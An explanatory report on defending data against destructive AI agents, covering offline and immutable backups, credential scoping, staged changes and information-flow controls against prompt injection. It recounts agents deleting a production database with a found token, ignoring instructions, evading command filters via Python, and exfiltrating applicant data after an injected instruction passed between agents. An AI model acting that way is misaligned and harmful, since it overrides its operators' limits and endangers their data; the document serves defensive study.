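A data diode does not strictly create an air gap, although Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* uses that term for the result. A diode fails both conditions of Shirey's definition, with or without Wilson's amendment, because a cable connects the two sides and the transfer is automatic. The vault does work like an air gap in the other direction, since nothing can return over the link. Staff restoring the data therefore have to carry it out or set up a separate connection.

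### Why another connected copy adds so little

Supporters of disconnection also argue from probability. Suppose a company keeps three copies of its records, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one credential can delete all three, and that the chance of someone or something misusing it is 0.5 percent a year. The chance of total loss is then also about 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times higher. As a formula, with *c* for the chance of misuse, *p* for the chance that one copy fails by itself and *n* for the number of copies:

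P(total loss) = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Adding copies shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny. The first term stays the same until at least one copy is out of the credential's reach. In the table, each copy has a 1 percent chance of failing on its own unless the row lists a different figure.

| Copies | Chance of losing all in a year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| Three, with no shared cause | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 years |
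| Three under one credential | 0.5% | 200 years |
| Four under one credential | 0.5% | 200 years |
| Three under one credential, one offline | 0.005% | 20,000 years |
| Three under one credential, one offline that is unreadable one time in ten | 0.05% | 2,000 years |
| Three under one credential, one offline except for one day a week | 0.08% | 1,300 years |

The percentages are illustrative, but the order of the rows doesn't depend much on them. An offline copy that is unreadable one time in ten still cuts the risk tenfold, while a fourth connected copy barely reduces it. The last row shows why rotation matters. If the company plugs in its only offline copy every Monday, an agent that deletes everything on a Monday will delete that copy too.

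The calculation favours any copy that the credential can't reach, and a locked cloud store under separate credentials might qualify. Supporters of disconnection can reply that a shared credential is only one of the things that can make copies fail together. Connected copies may also run the same storage software or depend on the same login service, and people may not notice the shared component until it fails. Google's engineers conclude that protecting against a failure in one layer of a system requires different components at that layer.

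### Gmail, 2011

In February 2011 some Gmail users found their accounts empty. Treynor (2011), in *Gmail back soon for everyone*, put the number at 0.02 percent of users and blamed a bug in an update to Google's storage software. The bug affected several of the copies of users' mail that Google kept in multiple data centres, but it could not affect the backup tapes because they were offline.

Treynor, a vice president at Google, warned on 28 February that the recovery might take longer than expected. By the following afternoon Google had read the remaining users' data back from tape, and late on 2 March it expected Gmail to be working normally for the vast majority of those affected. Google had never before used its tape system to restore live customer data on a large scale, but its engineers had rehearsed doing so many times. They say the rehearsals enabled them to estimate how long most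 of the work would take, and they finished within several hours of that estimate.

The software that Google trusted to manage the copies had deleted them. Nobody had misused a credential, so separate passwords for each data centre would not have helped. Such losses are apparently common. When Google studied 19 of its own recovery efforts, the most common losses that users noticed were deletions and broken links between pieces of data, caused by software bugs.

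The case is weaker evidence for an air gap. The engineers contrast the Gmail tapes with the music tapes that trucks took to offsite storage, which suggests the Gmail tapes stayed in Google's own buildings. In the Hacker News discussion, fishnchips, who says they worked on the tape team until 2014, recalls tape libraries with eight robots each. If the Gmail tapes were in libraries like those, software could still have loaded them. A different medium and separate backup software were enough to protect against this bug, but they might not have stopped an agent with credentials for the tape system.

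### Maersk, 2017

NotPetya reached Maersk through an update to MeDoc, a program for filing Ukrainian tax returns. The day before, an administrator with rights across the company's network had logged on to the server that ran MeDoc. The malware first stole that administrator's credential. It then infected 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, according to Computer Weekly's report of Banks's talk.

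The most serious loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft service that stores an organisation's user accounts and checks who may log in. Many servers each hold a copy of the directory and pass changes to the others. Maersk had 150 such servers, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, Powell says the malware destroyed both the primary and the backup systems, which Maersk had never thought possible.

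One copy of the directory survived because a power cut had shut down the server in Maersk's Lagos office. The local administrator removed the hard drive and took it on the company jet to Copenhagen, where staff used it to rebuild the network. The Cipher Brief places the server in Ghana, but Powell and Banks both give Lagos. Recovering the directory took nine days, and Powell thinks companies should aim for 24 hours.

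The two executives' accounts differ on how much the Lagos copy mattered. According to Riviera's report of Powell's talk, Maersk could recover only because of it. Banks estimated in 2025 that it saved up to four weeks, which implies that Maersk could have rebuilt the directory without it. That seems plausible for a list of user accounts, since Maersk could have registered its employees again, but an organisation that lost its only trial scans could not recreate them.

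Maersk is better evidence than Gmail that disconnection itself protects a copy. The Gmail tapes were offline, but they also differed from the online copies in medium and software. The Lagos server held the same directory and ran the same kind of software as the servers that NotPetya destroyed, and differed mainly in having no power. But it survived by luck, and the malware could well have infected it if the power had come back a few hours into the attack.

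Banks also saw the attack as a reason to restrict credentials. At a previous employer, nobody had permanent administrator rights, and staff had to request them for a limited period. Banks guessed that with the same rule at Maersk, NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000.

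## The case for online copies that nobody can delete

An organisation can also keep a copy online but prevent anyone from deleting it. Undeletable storage, which vendors usually call immutable or write-once storage, rejects any request to change or delete data before a set date, even from an administrator. Supporters of this approach agree that another copy adds almost no protection if the same credential can delete it, so they want a copy that no credential can delete.

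Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) applies the idea to agents. An agent needs broad permissions to do useful work, and those permissions may also cover the backups in the same account. Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, says that no user or agent, not even the account administrator, can alter or delete its write-once backups.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre addressed this problem for ransomware in its 2024 *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*. The first of its five principles is that backups should survive attempts to destroy them. A backup service can block deletion outright, keep deleted data recoverable, delay deletions, or refuse destructive requests from the customer's own accounts. None of these measures blocks everything an agent could do.

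### Locks with and without a key

Cloud providers offer write-once retention in two strengths. *Locking objects with Object Lock*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes both for S3, the AWS file storage service. In governance mode, most users can't delete a locked file, but a user with a special permission can by adding an extra line to the request. The AWS web console adds that line by default, so an administrator with this permission can delete a locked file just by clicking "delete".

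In compliance mode, no user can delete the file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who has full control of the account.

AWS backup vaults have the same two modes. Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* and *Backup vault* describe similar choices, as does Microsoft for Azure.

| Service | Setting that a privileged user can weaken | Setting that no user can weaken |
|---|---|---|
| AWS file storage | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
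| AWS backup vaults | Governance mode | Compliance mode, after a grace period of at least three days |
| Google Cloud file storage | Unlocked retention policy | Locked retention policy |
| Google Cloud backup vaults | Minimum retention period, before the lock's effective date | Minimum retention period, after that date |
| Azure backup vaults | "Enabled" | "Enabled and locked" |

An agent with an administrator's credential can weaken any setting in the middle column and then delete the data, as criminals already do. According to PCrisk's *Threat Actor Storm-0501 Deploys Ransomware In Cloud Environments*, when the attackers could not delete data stored in Azure, they removed the immutability policies and tried again.

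The settings in the right-hand column still need checking. Someone with the right permissions can remove the lock on an AWS vault during its grace period, which a customer can set to as long as 36,500 days, about a century. Google lets customers set a vault's minimum retention to zero days, which by itself protects nothing.

Retention also ends, so once a seven-year lock on the hospital group's trial scans expired, anyone with ordinary delete permission could remove them. AWS has a better option for such records, in which the expiry date keeps moving forward until someone releases a hold. If the group sets a duration of one year in compliance mode, whoever releases the hold must still wait a year before deleting anything. A "legal hold" has no expiry date either, but any user with the right permission can lift it immediately.

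Even with a compliance lock, an agent can make the live data unusable. It can save a garbled file under the same name as a locked one, and S3 will store the garbled file as the newest version. If the agent sends an ordinary delete request, S3 reports success and adds a marker that makes the file look deleted to most programs. The locked version still exists in both cases, but staff have to know to look for it.

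A lock also doesn't prevent exposure. AWS notes that its vault lock doesn't stop someone from sharing certain disk snapshots with another account. Blocking that requires a separate restriction.

### Soft delete and delayed deletion

Soft delete hides deleted data but keeps it recoverable for a fixed period. In Google's file storage, that period is seven days by default and 90 at most, according to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*. For Azure backups, it is 14 to 180 days, and the default 14 days are free, according to Microsoft's *Secure by default*.

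Soft delete works well for accidents. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, Google's customers have a week to notice. It works less well if the agent switches soft delete off first. Google applies the policy in force at the moment of deletion, so files already deleted can still be recovered, but any file deleted afterwards is gone at once. Soft delete is also useless if the agent deletes the whole project, the container that holds a customer's cloud resources.

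Microsoft is closing this gap by making soft delete compulsory for Azure backups. In regions where the change is still in preview, older API versions can still disable soft delete and delete backups immediately. Whether an agent can switch it off might therefore depend on the age of the command-line tool on its machine. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Backup* recommends setting an alert for any attempt to disable soft delete.

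Delayed deletion leaves the data in normal use until a waiting period ends. Railway introduced a delay after an agent deleted PocketOS's database. Soft delete hides the data immediately, so somebody may notice the loss, but a delayed deletion changes nothing visible until it takes effect. The NCSC considers the method effective only if an alert goes out too. The alert has to reach someone even when the customer's own systems are compromised, and an email to a shared inbox that an agent sorts might not reach anyone.

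### Adding without removing

An append-only credential lets a machine add backups but not overwrite or remove them. James L recommended these credentials in 2019 for machines that write to cloud backups, and compared the result to traditional write-once storage. They seem well suited to agents, because an agent's machine can keep saving copies without being able to destroy the old ones.

The storage eventually fills up, though, so some other credential must be able to delete. An attacker who can only add data can trick the holder of that credential into deleting the real backups. *Security considerations in append-only mode*, part of the manual for the backup program rustic, explains how. Suppose an administrator's clean-up rule keeps the newest snapshot from each of the last three weeks. The attacker adds an empty snapshot to each week, with a false timestamp slightly later than the real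 snapshot's. The next clean-up keeps the three empty snapshots and deletes the real ones.

Rustic's developers advise a rule that keeps every snapshot from a given period, such as the last seven days. The real snapshots then survive beside the junk, and the administrator has a chance to notice the attack. But with a seven-day rule, the attack still works if the clean-up runs eight days after the last good snapshot. A user on the forum of restic, another backup program, proposes in *Security suggestion for append-only servers* that the server should reject snapshots backdated by more than an hour or so.

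### Separate accounts and second approvers

Administrators of the live system often control its backups too. AWS recommends a recovery account with its own identities, encryption keys and network paths, so that nobody can use a credential from the production account to change the backup settings. Staff restore and check the data in a third environment, which has no connection to production or the internet.

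AWS also sells a vault that stores backups in an account that AWS owns. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, the vault is always in compliance mode. Despite "air-gapped" in its name, the vault stays connected, so its isolation is only logical.

A separate account needs separate administrators. If one engineer is signed in to both accounts on the same laptop, an agent running on that laptop may be able to use both.

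Some operations have to remain possible, such as deleting the backups of a retired server. For these, an organisation can require a second person's approval. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* describes how this works in Azure:

1. A security administrator creates a "Resource Guard", preferably in a different subscription from the backup vault. It lists the operations that need approval, such as deleting backups or shortening their retention.
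2. The backup administrator links the vault to the guard but gets only read access to the guard itself. With more, they could approve their own requests.
3. When the backup administrator wants to carry out a listed operation, they ask for a temporary role on the guard.
4. The security administrator approves, and the role expires after a set time.

Disabling soft delete and removing the approval requirement always need a second approver. Without one, a single administrator could do either immediately. In Microsoft's training scenario, an attacker with one stolen backup credential weakens the protections, deletes every backup and launches ransomware within 30 minutes.

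Microsoft recommends giving automated accounts a lesser role that can run and restore backups but not delete them. This is sensible for agents too, because an agent with the backup administrator's credential might use an approval meant for something else. The approval grants a temporary role, which may cover more than one command before it expires. In small organisations, Microsoft lets one person request and approve access from separate accounts. This should stop a thief with one password, but it protects much less against an agent that can use everything on that person's computer.

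The NCSC suggests a stricter version, in which the provider refuses all destructive requests from the customer's accounts, whether a person or a machine sends them. The customer and provider confirm any exception through another channel agreed in advance, so an agent would need to compromise a second, unrelated system. This safeguard still depends on the approver reading each request, and someone who receives twenty routine ones a week may stop reading them.

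### Vaults that connect on a timer

A timed vault keeps its network ports shut except during a scheduled transfer. For example, it might open a connection at 02:00, fetch the latest copy and close the connection an hour later. Outside that hour, a delete command sent over the network has no effect on the vault.

Agents often run scheduled jobs at night, when backups also run, so a vault open for one hour in 24 could be reachable during more than the roughly 4 percent of agent mistakes expected if they came at random times. The vault therefore needs a lock that protects its contents during the transfer and, like a vault behind a data diode, must keep its old copies when new ones arrive.

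If staff can change the timer's schedule from the ordinary office network, an agent with their credentials can too, and the vault is then little better than any other online store. Putting the controls inside the vault, where staff can reach them only in person, brings it much closer to physical disconnection.

### Ruining a backup without deleting it

The NCSC's second, third and fourth principles deal with attackers who can make a backup useless without having to delete the data themselves.

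An attacker can lock the customer out by deleting the accounts that have access. AWS acknowledges that if an intruder gains root access to a customer's backup account, the backups become inaccessible, though still safely stored. The NCSC's second principle is that no attacker should be able to cut off all customer access. The NCSC suggests an emergency route that works when all the customer's IT is down, such as a passphrase that the customer stores physically and gives to the provider by telephone.

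AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* lets a recovery account reach the backups after the main account is lost, once enough members of an approval team agree. The team belongs to a second AWS organisation set up in advance. Microsoft's second approver, by contrast, guards against destructive changes.

Closing an account is a more serious form of lockout. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days, then deletes the contents of its backup vaults, even if they were locked. During those 90 days, the approvers can still restore or copy the backups in the logically air-gapped vault. An agent with sufficient rights could close an account after being told to tidy up unused ones. A company would probably notice within hours if its main account closed, but it might take much longer to notice the closure of an account that held only old trial scans.

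If a service keeps only the latest 30 backups, an attacker can flood it with 30 corrupted ones in an afternoon and push out every good one. A malfunctioning agent that saved an empty backup every few minutes would do the same. The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed period rather than keeping a fixed number of them, for example daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. It also says customers should be able to choose which version to restore.

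To find a clean backup, AWS advises investigators to establish when the problem began, start with the newest backup from before that date, and work backward until one passes every check. Besides scanning for malware, staff need to run tests that fit the data, such as checking that a database is still consistent, because altered data may look normal to a malware scan. Locking backups doesn't help if the corruption began before the oldest remaining one was made.

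The third attack is to destroy the encryption key, which makes an encrypted backup useless. The key may sit in a separate service with separate permissions. Google refuses to destroy keys that encrypt locked files until the files' retention periods have passed. By default, AWS's logically air-gapped vault uses a key that AWS owns. AWS recommends that customers who prefer to control the key hold it in a different account.

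The NCSC suggests that providers also let customers print a master key on paper, as text or a QR code, and put it in a safe. So even guidance for online backups recommends keeping one item offline, the key that everything else depends on.

An attacker can also encrypt the data again with a new key, as Storm-0501 did with the Azure storage that it couldn't delete.

The fifth principle is that the service should raise an alert when someone attempts a significant change, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Significant changes include mass deletion requests, changes to retention periods or administrator accounts, and a backup that stops running. A blocked deletion does no harm by itself, but it may be the first sign that an agent is working on the wrong system.

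### Is a closed cloud store as good as an unplugged drive?

James L claims that a cloud store which denies connections between backups gives "the same level of confidence" as an unplugged drive, provided that users have secure logins and only a few machines can connect. The claim also depends on those machines having no valid credentials between backups and being able only to add data during a backup. Ransomware could then reach the store only from an authorised machine during a backup, and it still couldn't overwrite the older copies.

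The two are equally safe only if several other conditions also hold. The provider's software must deny every connection it should, and no bug or member of the provider's staff must be able to destroy the data behind it. No credential within an agent's reach must be able to reopen the store, issue new credentials to a machine, or delete the store through the control plane. Deletion is easy to overlook, because a rule that blocks access to the files may not block a command to delete the storage that holds them. Someone or something must also close the store after every backup, and there must be no second way in.

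An unplugged drive in a drawer depends on fewer conditions. It must work when someone plugs it in and be kept safe from theft and damage, but no mistake in a cloud account can connect it. Anyone can also see whether it is unplugged.

An organisation can make James L's claim much stronger by adding a compliance lock in a separate account, because the data then survives even if an agent that administers the main account reopens the connection. The organisation still has to trust the provider.

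### The lock is software too

The main objection to undeletable storage is that it requires trusting the provider. "Nobody can delete it" means that the provider's software will reject a delete request. The provider wrote that software, can change it, and may have made mistakes in it. The Gmail bug of 2011 destroyed mail without a delete request, so a lock that only checks requests would not have stopped it. Providers also have outages and go out of business, and attackers study their systems.

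The providers' own rules also have exceptions. In S3, the only way to delete a file in compliance mode before its retention period ends is to delete the AWS account. When a Google customer locks a retention policy, Google adds a block on deleting the project, but a project owner can remove that block. In *How can i delete a bucket with retention policy?*, a thread on a Google forum, a user who had locked storage asked how to unlock it. The answer was to wait until every file's retention period had passed or delete the entire project.

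The vault must also be locked before anything goes wrong. Microsoft points out that an attacker who takes over the administrator's credential early enough can prevent anyone from ever locking it.

Locks that nobody can remove also cause problems. AWS warns that once the grace period ends, backups with a retention period of "Always" stay in a locked vault forever, and the customer keeps paying to store them. A lock can also prevent deletions that privacy law requires.

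Supporters of online copies reply that physical disconnection depends on people, who are less reliable than software at dull, repetitive work. Someone has to eject the tape every week, take it to the vault and bring it back for testing. The NCSC's *Our new principles to help make cloud backups more resilient* says that automatic backups can be very valuable to a busy organisation, although a determined attacker may find weaknesses in cloud backups.

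Automation also keeps the copies more recent. If an agent deletes the database, a company that backs up to tape weekly can lose up to seven days of work, while one that backs up hourly to a locked online store loses an hour's work at most. AWS can also run restore tests on a schedule and let customers add their own checks, which a company with tapes on a shelf would have to do by hand.

In the illustrative figures used earlier, one credential can delete three copies, and the chance of misuse is 0.5 percent a year. Adding a tape that is unreadable one time in ten brings the annual chance of total loss to about 0.05 percent. Adding a locked online copy that fails one time in a hundred brings it to about 0.005 percent. The locked copy is much safer on these figures, though well-tested tapes could reverse the result. The estimate for the locked copy holds only if whatever destroys the other three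 doesn't also defeat the lock, as would happen if someone closed an account that held all four.

The reply is strongest for operational data, which changes all day, so a copy quickly loses value as it ages. It is weaker for finished records such as the trial scans, because a tape from last year is as good as one from last night. But an online store can compare every scan with its checksum each night, while a damaged tape may go unnoticed until someone fetches it.

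## The case for restricting the agent instead of moving the data

Tapes and locked vaults help only after something has happened to the live data. Suppose the hospital group lets an agent reschedule appointments, and at 09:00 it starts sending patients to the wrong clinics. Staff notice at noon and restore the bookings from backup by 15:00, but the group has still lost most of a day's clinics. If the agent had instead emailed patient histories to a stranger, restoring a backup would not have undone the disclosure.

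People who want to restrict the agent point to losses like these. Agents are useful mainly because they work on operational data, and the group can't disconnect its bookings without closing its clinics. Since the data has to stay where it is, they would limit what the agent is allowed to do with it.

### Instructions and permissions

The easiest restriction to write is an instruction, such as "never delete anything in production", but the model receives it as more text and may not follow it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent had not followed its instructions. One agent wrote that it would "skip the step of checking the rules" when it was absorbed in a problem. In 28 reports, the model could no longer see the instruction because the surrounding software shortens long sessions,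 so a more obedient model would not have helped.

A permission doesn't depend on the model's behavior, because another system enforces it. If the agent's database login has no right to delete records, the database rejects any delete command, whatever led the model to write it.

Many agent products screen the text of each command before running it. This safeguard looks like a permission but is weaker, because a filter that blocks the usual delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues counted 52 reports in which filters failed because they checked a command's wording and not its effect. A restriction is therefore safest in the system that holds the data, since every deletion has to go through that system however the agent words the command.

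### How much a credential opens

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. As examples of breaking this rule, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Railway, the company that hosted the PocketOS database, offers four levels of access. Abdelwahab lists them from broadest to narrowest:

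| Credential | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across every workspace the user belongs to |
| Workspace token | One workspace, such as a team's |
| Project token | One project, or a single environment within it |
| OAuth, a standard for connecting outside apps | Only what the user has agreed to |

The agent that deleted the PocketOS database had found an account token on the user's machine. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the right choice of token obvious, and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required. A token for another project could not have deleted that volume. But a project token that covered production might have been able to, because Abdelwahab describes the first three token levels by what they give access to, not by which actions they permit. A good credential for an agent limits both.

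A third limit is on how long credentials last. The six agencies recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing those for high-impact actions only when they are needed. Railway's newer connection for AI tools partly follows this approach. The user chooses which workspaces and projects it can reach, and its tokens are short-lived and not kept on disk. Abdelwahab adds that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", which seems too strong, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Expiry protects against someone finding an old token later, but it does little to prevent a mistake during the job, because a deletion takes only one request.

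### Test environments, read-only copies and staged changes

An agent often doesn't need the live data. Developers can let it try a new version of the appointment software in a test environment, with invented patients and a separate database. The credentials have to be separate too, because even if PocketOS had kept test and production perfectly apart, an account token would still have given access to both.

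For analysis, the hospital group can give the agent a read-only login to last night's copy of the bookings. The agent can then count missed appointments but can't cancel bookings. It can still leak whatever it reads, so staff should remove names and addresses from the copy first.

When an agent does have to make changes, software can stage them, holding them apart from the live system until someone accepts them. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes, such as removing a database, into a list that the user can review before anything takes effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that stages changes to files. It also takes snapshots as the agent works, so that the agent can inspect what a command did and undo it. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent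 like part of the task, but it was still only staged, so the user could reject it.

Staging suits software and documents better than bookings. If a patient phones to move an appointment, the receptionist needs the change to show immediately, not after a review at the end of the day. Software can't stage an email either, because nobody can recall it once it has gone.

That leaves actions that nobody can undo. The six agencies want a person to approve these beforehand, and they give deleting critical records as an example. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed them.

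### A rule against leaks and a rule against corruption

An organisation can also use its classification labels to restrict an agent. Blocking the agent from files above its level doesn't prevent every leak, because an agent with access to restricted files can still paste one into a public page.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked on military computer security at the MITRE Corporation in the 1970s, closed the gap with a second rule. A program still may not read above its own level, but it also may not write below it. An agent at the restricted level can then read the public page but can't add to it.

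Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the two rules to protect data from corruption. His levels rank data by reliability rather than secrecy.

| Model | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula, against leaks | Not above the program's own level | Not below it |
| Biba, against corruption | Not below the program's own level | Not above it |

The difference matters for deletion because Bell–LaPadula, in its basic form, allows writing upwards, so an agent cleared only for public data could overwrite a restricted file that it can't read. It also wouldn't protect a land registry's only set of old survey maps, since the maps are public. Under Biba's rule, the registry could give the maps a high integrity level and the agent a low one, and the storage would refuse any change the agent tried to make to them. Most company labels record only secrecy, so an organisation that wants this protection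 has to add a second label for integrity.

### Labels that follow the data

Fixed levels suit an agent poorly when it reads a trusted price list and a stranger's email within the same minute. Newer designs label each piece of data and recalculate the labels as the agent works. They mainly defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page.

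Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe one such design, Microsoft's FIDES. Each item carries a label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything made from two items, *x* and *y*, gets the combined label:

label(result) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the stricter combination of two labels. Combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

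Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against a policy. It permits a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the request, and an outgoing message only if every recipient is allowed to read the contents. The first check is close to Biba's rule and the second to Bell and LaPadula's.

With these checks alone, a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most further work. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward an email without reading it. To check whether the email asks for a meeting, it can query a second model, which has no tools, and restrict the answer to yes or no. A malicious email might still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry its instructions back to the first model.

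CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any data. A second model, which has no tools, handles the untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy allows or denies each tool call. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

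### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Both teams tested their designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and malicious instructions planted in the data. In CaMeL's own tests two attacks succeeded, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). One counted as a success because of a quirk in the scoring. In the other, the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said, and CaMeL's designers don't claim to protect against that.

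Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent running GPT-4o, and none on FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables was not enough on its own. However, the protection reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

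| Agent, with GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of these losses are deliberate, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other losses came from a model that mixed up its variables, and a better model made fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

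Tests from 2026 show the same pattern. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL, all 629 attacks failed, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design completed 59 but let a few attacks through. *APPA* (2026) tries to find a permitted way for the agent to continue after a blocked call. In tests on the AgentThreatBench benchmark and a set of enterprise workflows, it kept 64 to 91 percent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

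Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models, in a version of AgentDojo where one agent delegates work to others. They found a new weakness. In one test, a database of job applicants contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent handled the text as untrusted data, but then included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the request as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent was running CaMeL. The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends such data through a separate channel. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The percentage of ordinary tasks completed depended heavily on the model:

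| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, leaving out tasks it refused | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

The drawback of using CaMeL is shrinking as models improve. Its benefit on this benchmark is shrinking too, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on that resistance, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in large-scale tests.

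For anyone worried about deletion, a more serious limitation is that these labels might not have prevented the loss of the PocketOS database. FIDES and CaMeL check whether untrusted data has influenced an action and where information is going. According to Abdelwahab, the agent decided that a deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. If everything it had read was trusted, FIDES would have had no grounds to block the command. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES, acknowledges that labels can't rule out a model's own errors, such as misreading its task.

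Biba's original rule would have prevented it, provided that the agent had a lower integrity level than the database. The refusal depends only on the two levels, whatever the agent's reasons. The drawback is that the agent can't change those records at all. That doesn't matter for the trial scans, which nobody should ever change, but an agent that manages bookings would be useless under the same rule.

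Labels can also miss some kinds of influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) points out that untrusted text can affect an agent through a paraphrase, a decision or a memory kept between sessions. The paper's tool traced such influence much better than FIDES, but it works after the event, on records of what the agent did.

### What the six agencies advise

In their May 2026 guidance, the agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is more cautious than what most advocates of restriction propose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August, after an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

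Read literally, this would keep agents away from patient histories altogether, and most of the argument for restricting them on operational data would no longer apply. But the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents more widely, because they also explain how to control agents that could delete critical records.

They recommend segmentation, with separate agents for separate functions and strict boundaries where one agent hands work to another. High-risk agents belong in their own domains, and no agent should be able to write to the logs that record its actions. Organisations should give agents little access at first and extend it in phases.

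The design section's guidance on approval calls for human control points throughout the work, including a way to interrupt a running task. It also asks for actions to be reversible. The agencies use "rollback", though, to mean returning an agent to an earlier, well-behaved version or reducing its autonomy. Neither restores a deleted table, so an organisation that follows the advice still needs a backup.

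### People who approve everything

Approval protects data only if the approver is paying attention. According to *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93 percent of permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) are better evidence, because software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time.

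Even a careful approver may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may be somewhere else. For example, an approver can't tell from a request to delete a volume with a long identifier that the volume holds the only trial scans.

Supporters of restriction reply that agents should ask less often and show more when they do. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, asks only when the labels can't show that an action complies with the policy. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, it completed 59 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24 percent for an agent that asked before every consequential action. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving each job. This means nine fewer interruptions, but if the email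 is malicious, the user has approved all ten jobs.

Flowsh, also from Microsoft, runs an agent's commands against a staged copy of the files and asks for approval of the resulting changes. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a command-line benchmark. However, its task completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office work and 9.7 points lower on the command-line benchmark.

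These are large savings, and they probably do make people read the remaining requests more carefully. But the system drops requests based on labels, which don't detect an agent's honest mistakes. A person reviewing some of the dropped requests might have noticed that the agent was about to delete the wrong thing. An organisation that adopts such a system should still require approval for every permanent deletion of a critical record, even when the labels show no problem. These deletions should be rare enough that people don't start approving them out of habit.

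### Forgotten tokens and growing permissions

Restricting one credential does little if the agent can find a stronger one. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, and an old token in a configuration file may provide one. The agencies propose a registry of every agent and key, with access denied to anything that isn't on it. A forgotten token would then be useless, as long as the storage provider checks the registry. If the provider accepts any valid token, as Railway did, the organisation has to find and cancel the old ones itself.

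Permissions also tend to grow. The agencies describe a purchasing agent that gets broad access to finance, email and contracts so it can work smoothly, and nobody reviews that access after the first day. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool it uses can then change contracts and approve payments. On a smaller scale, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that each click on "always allow" silently widens what an agent may do.

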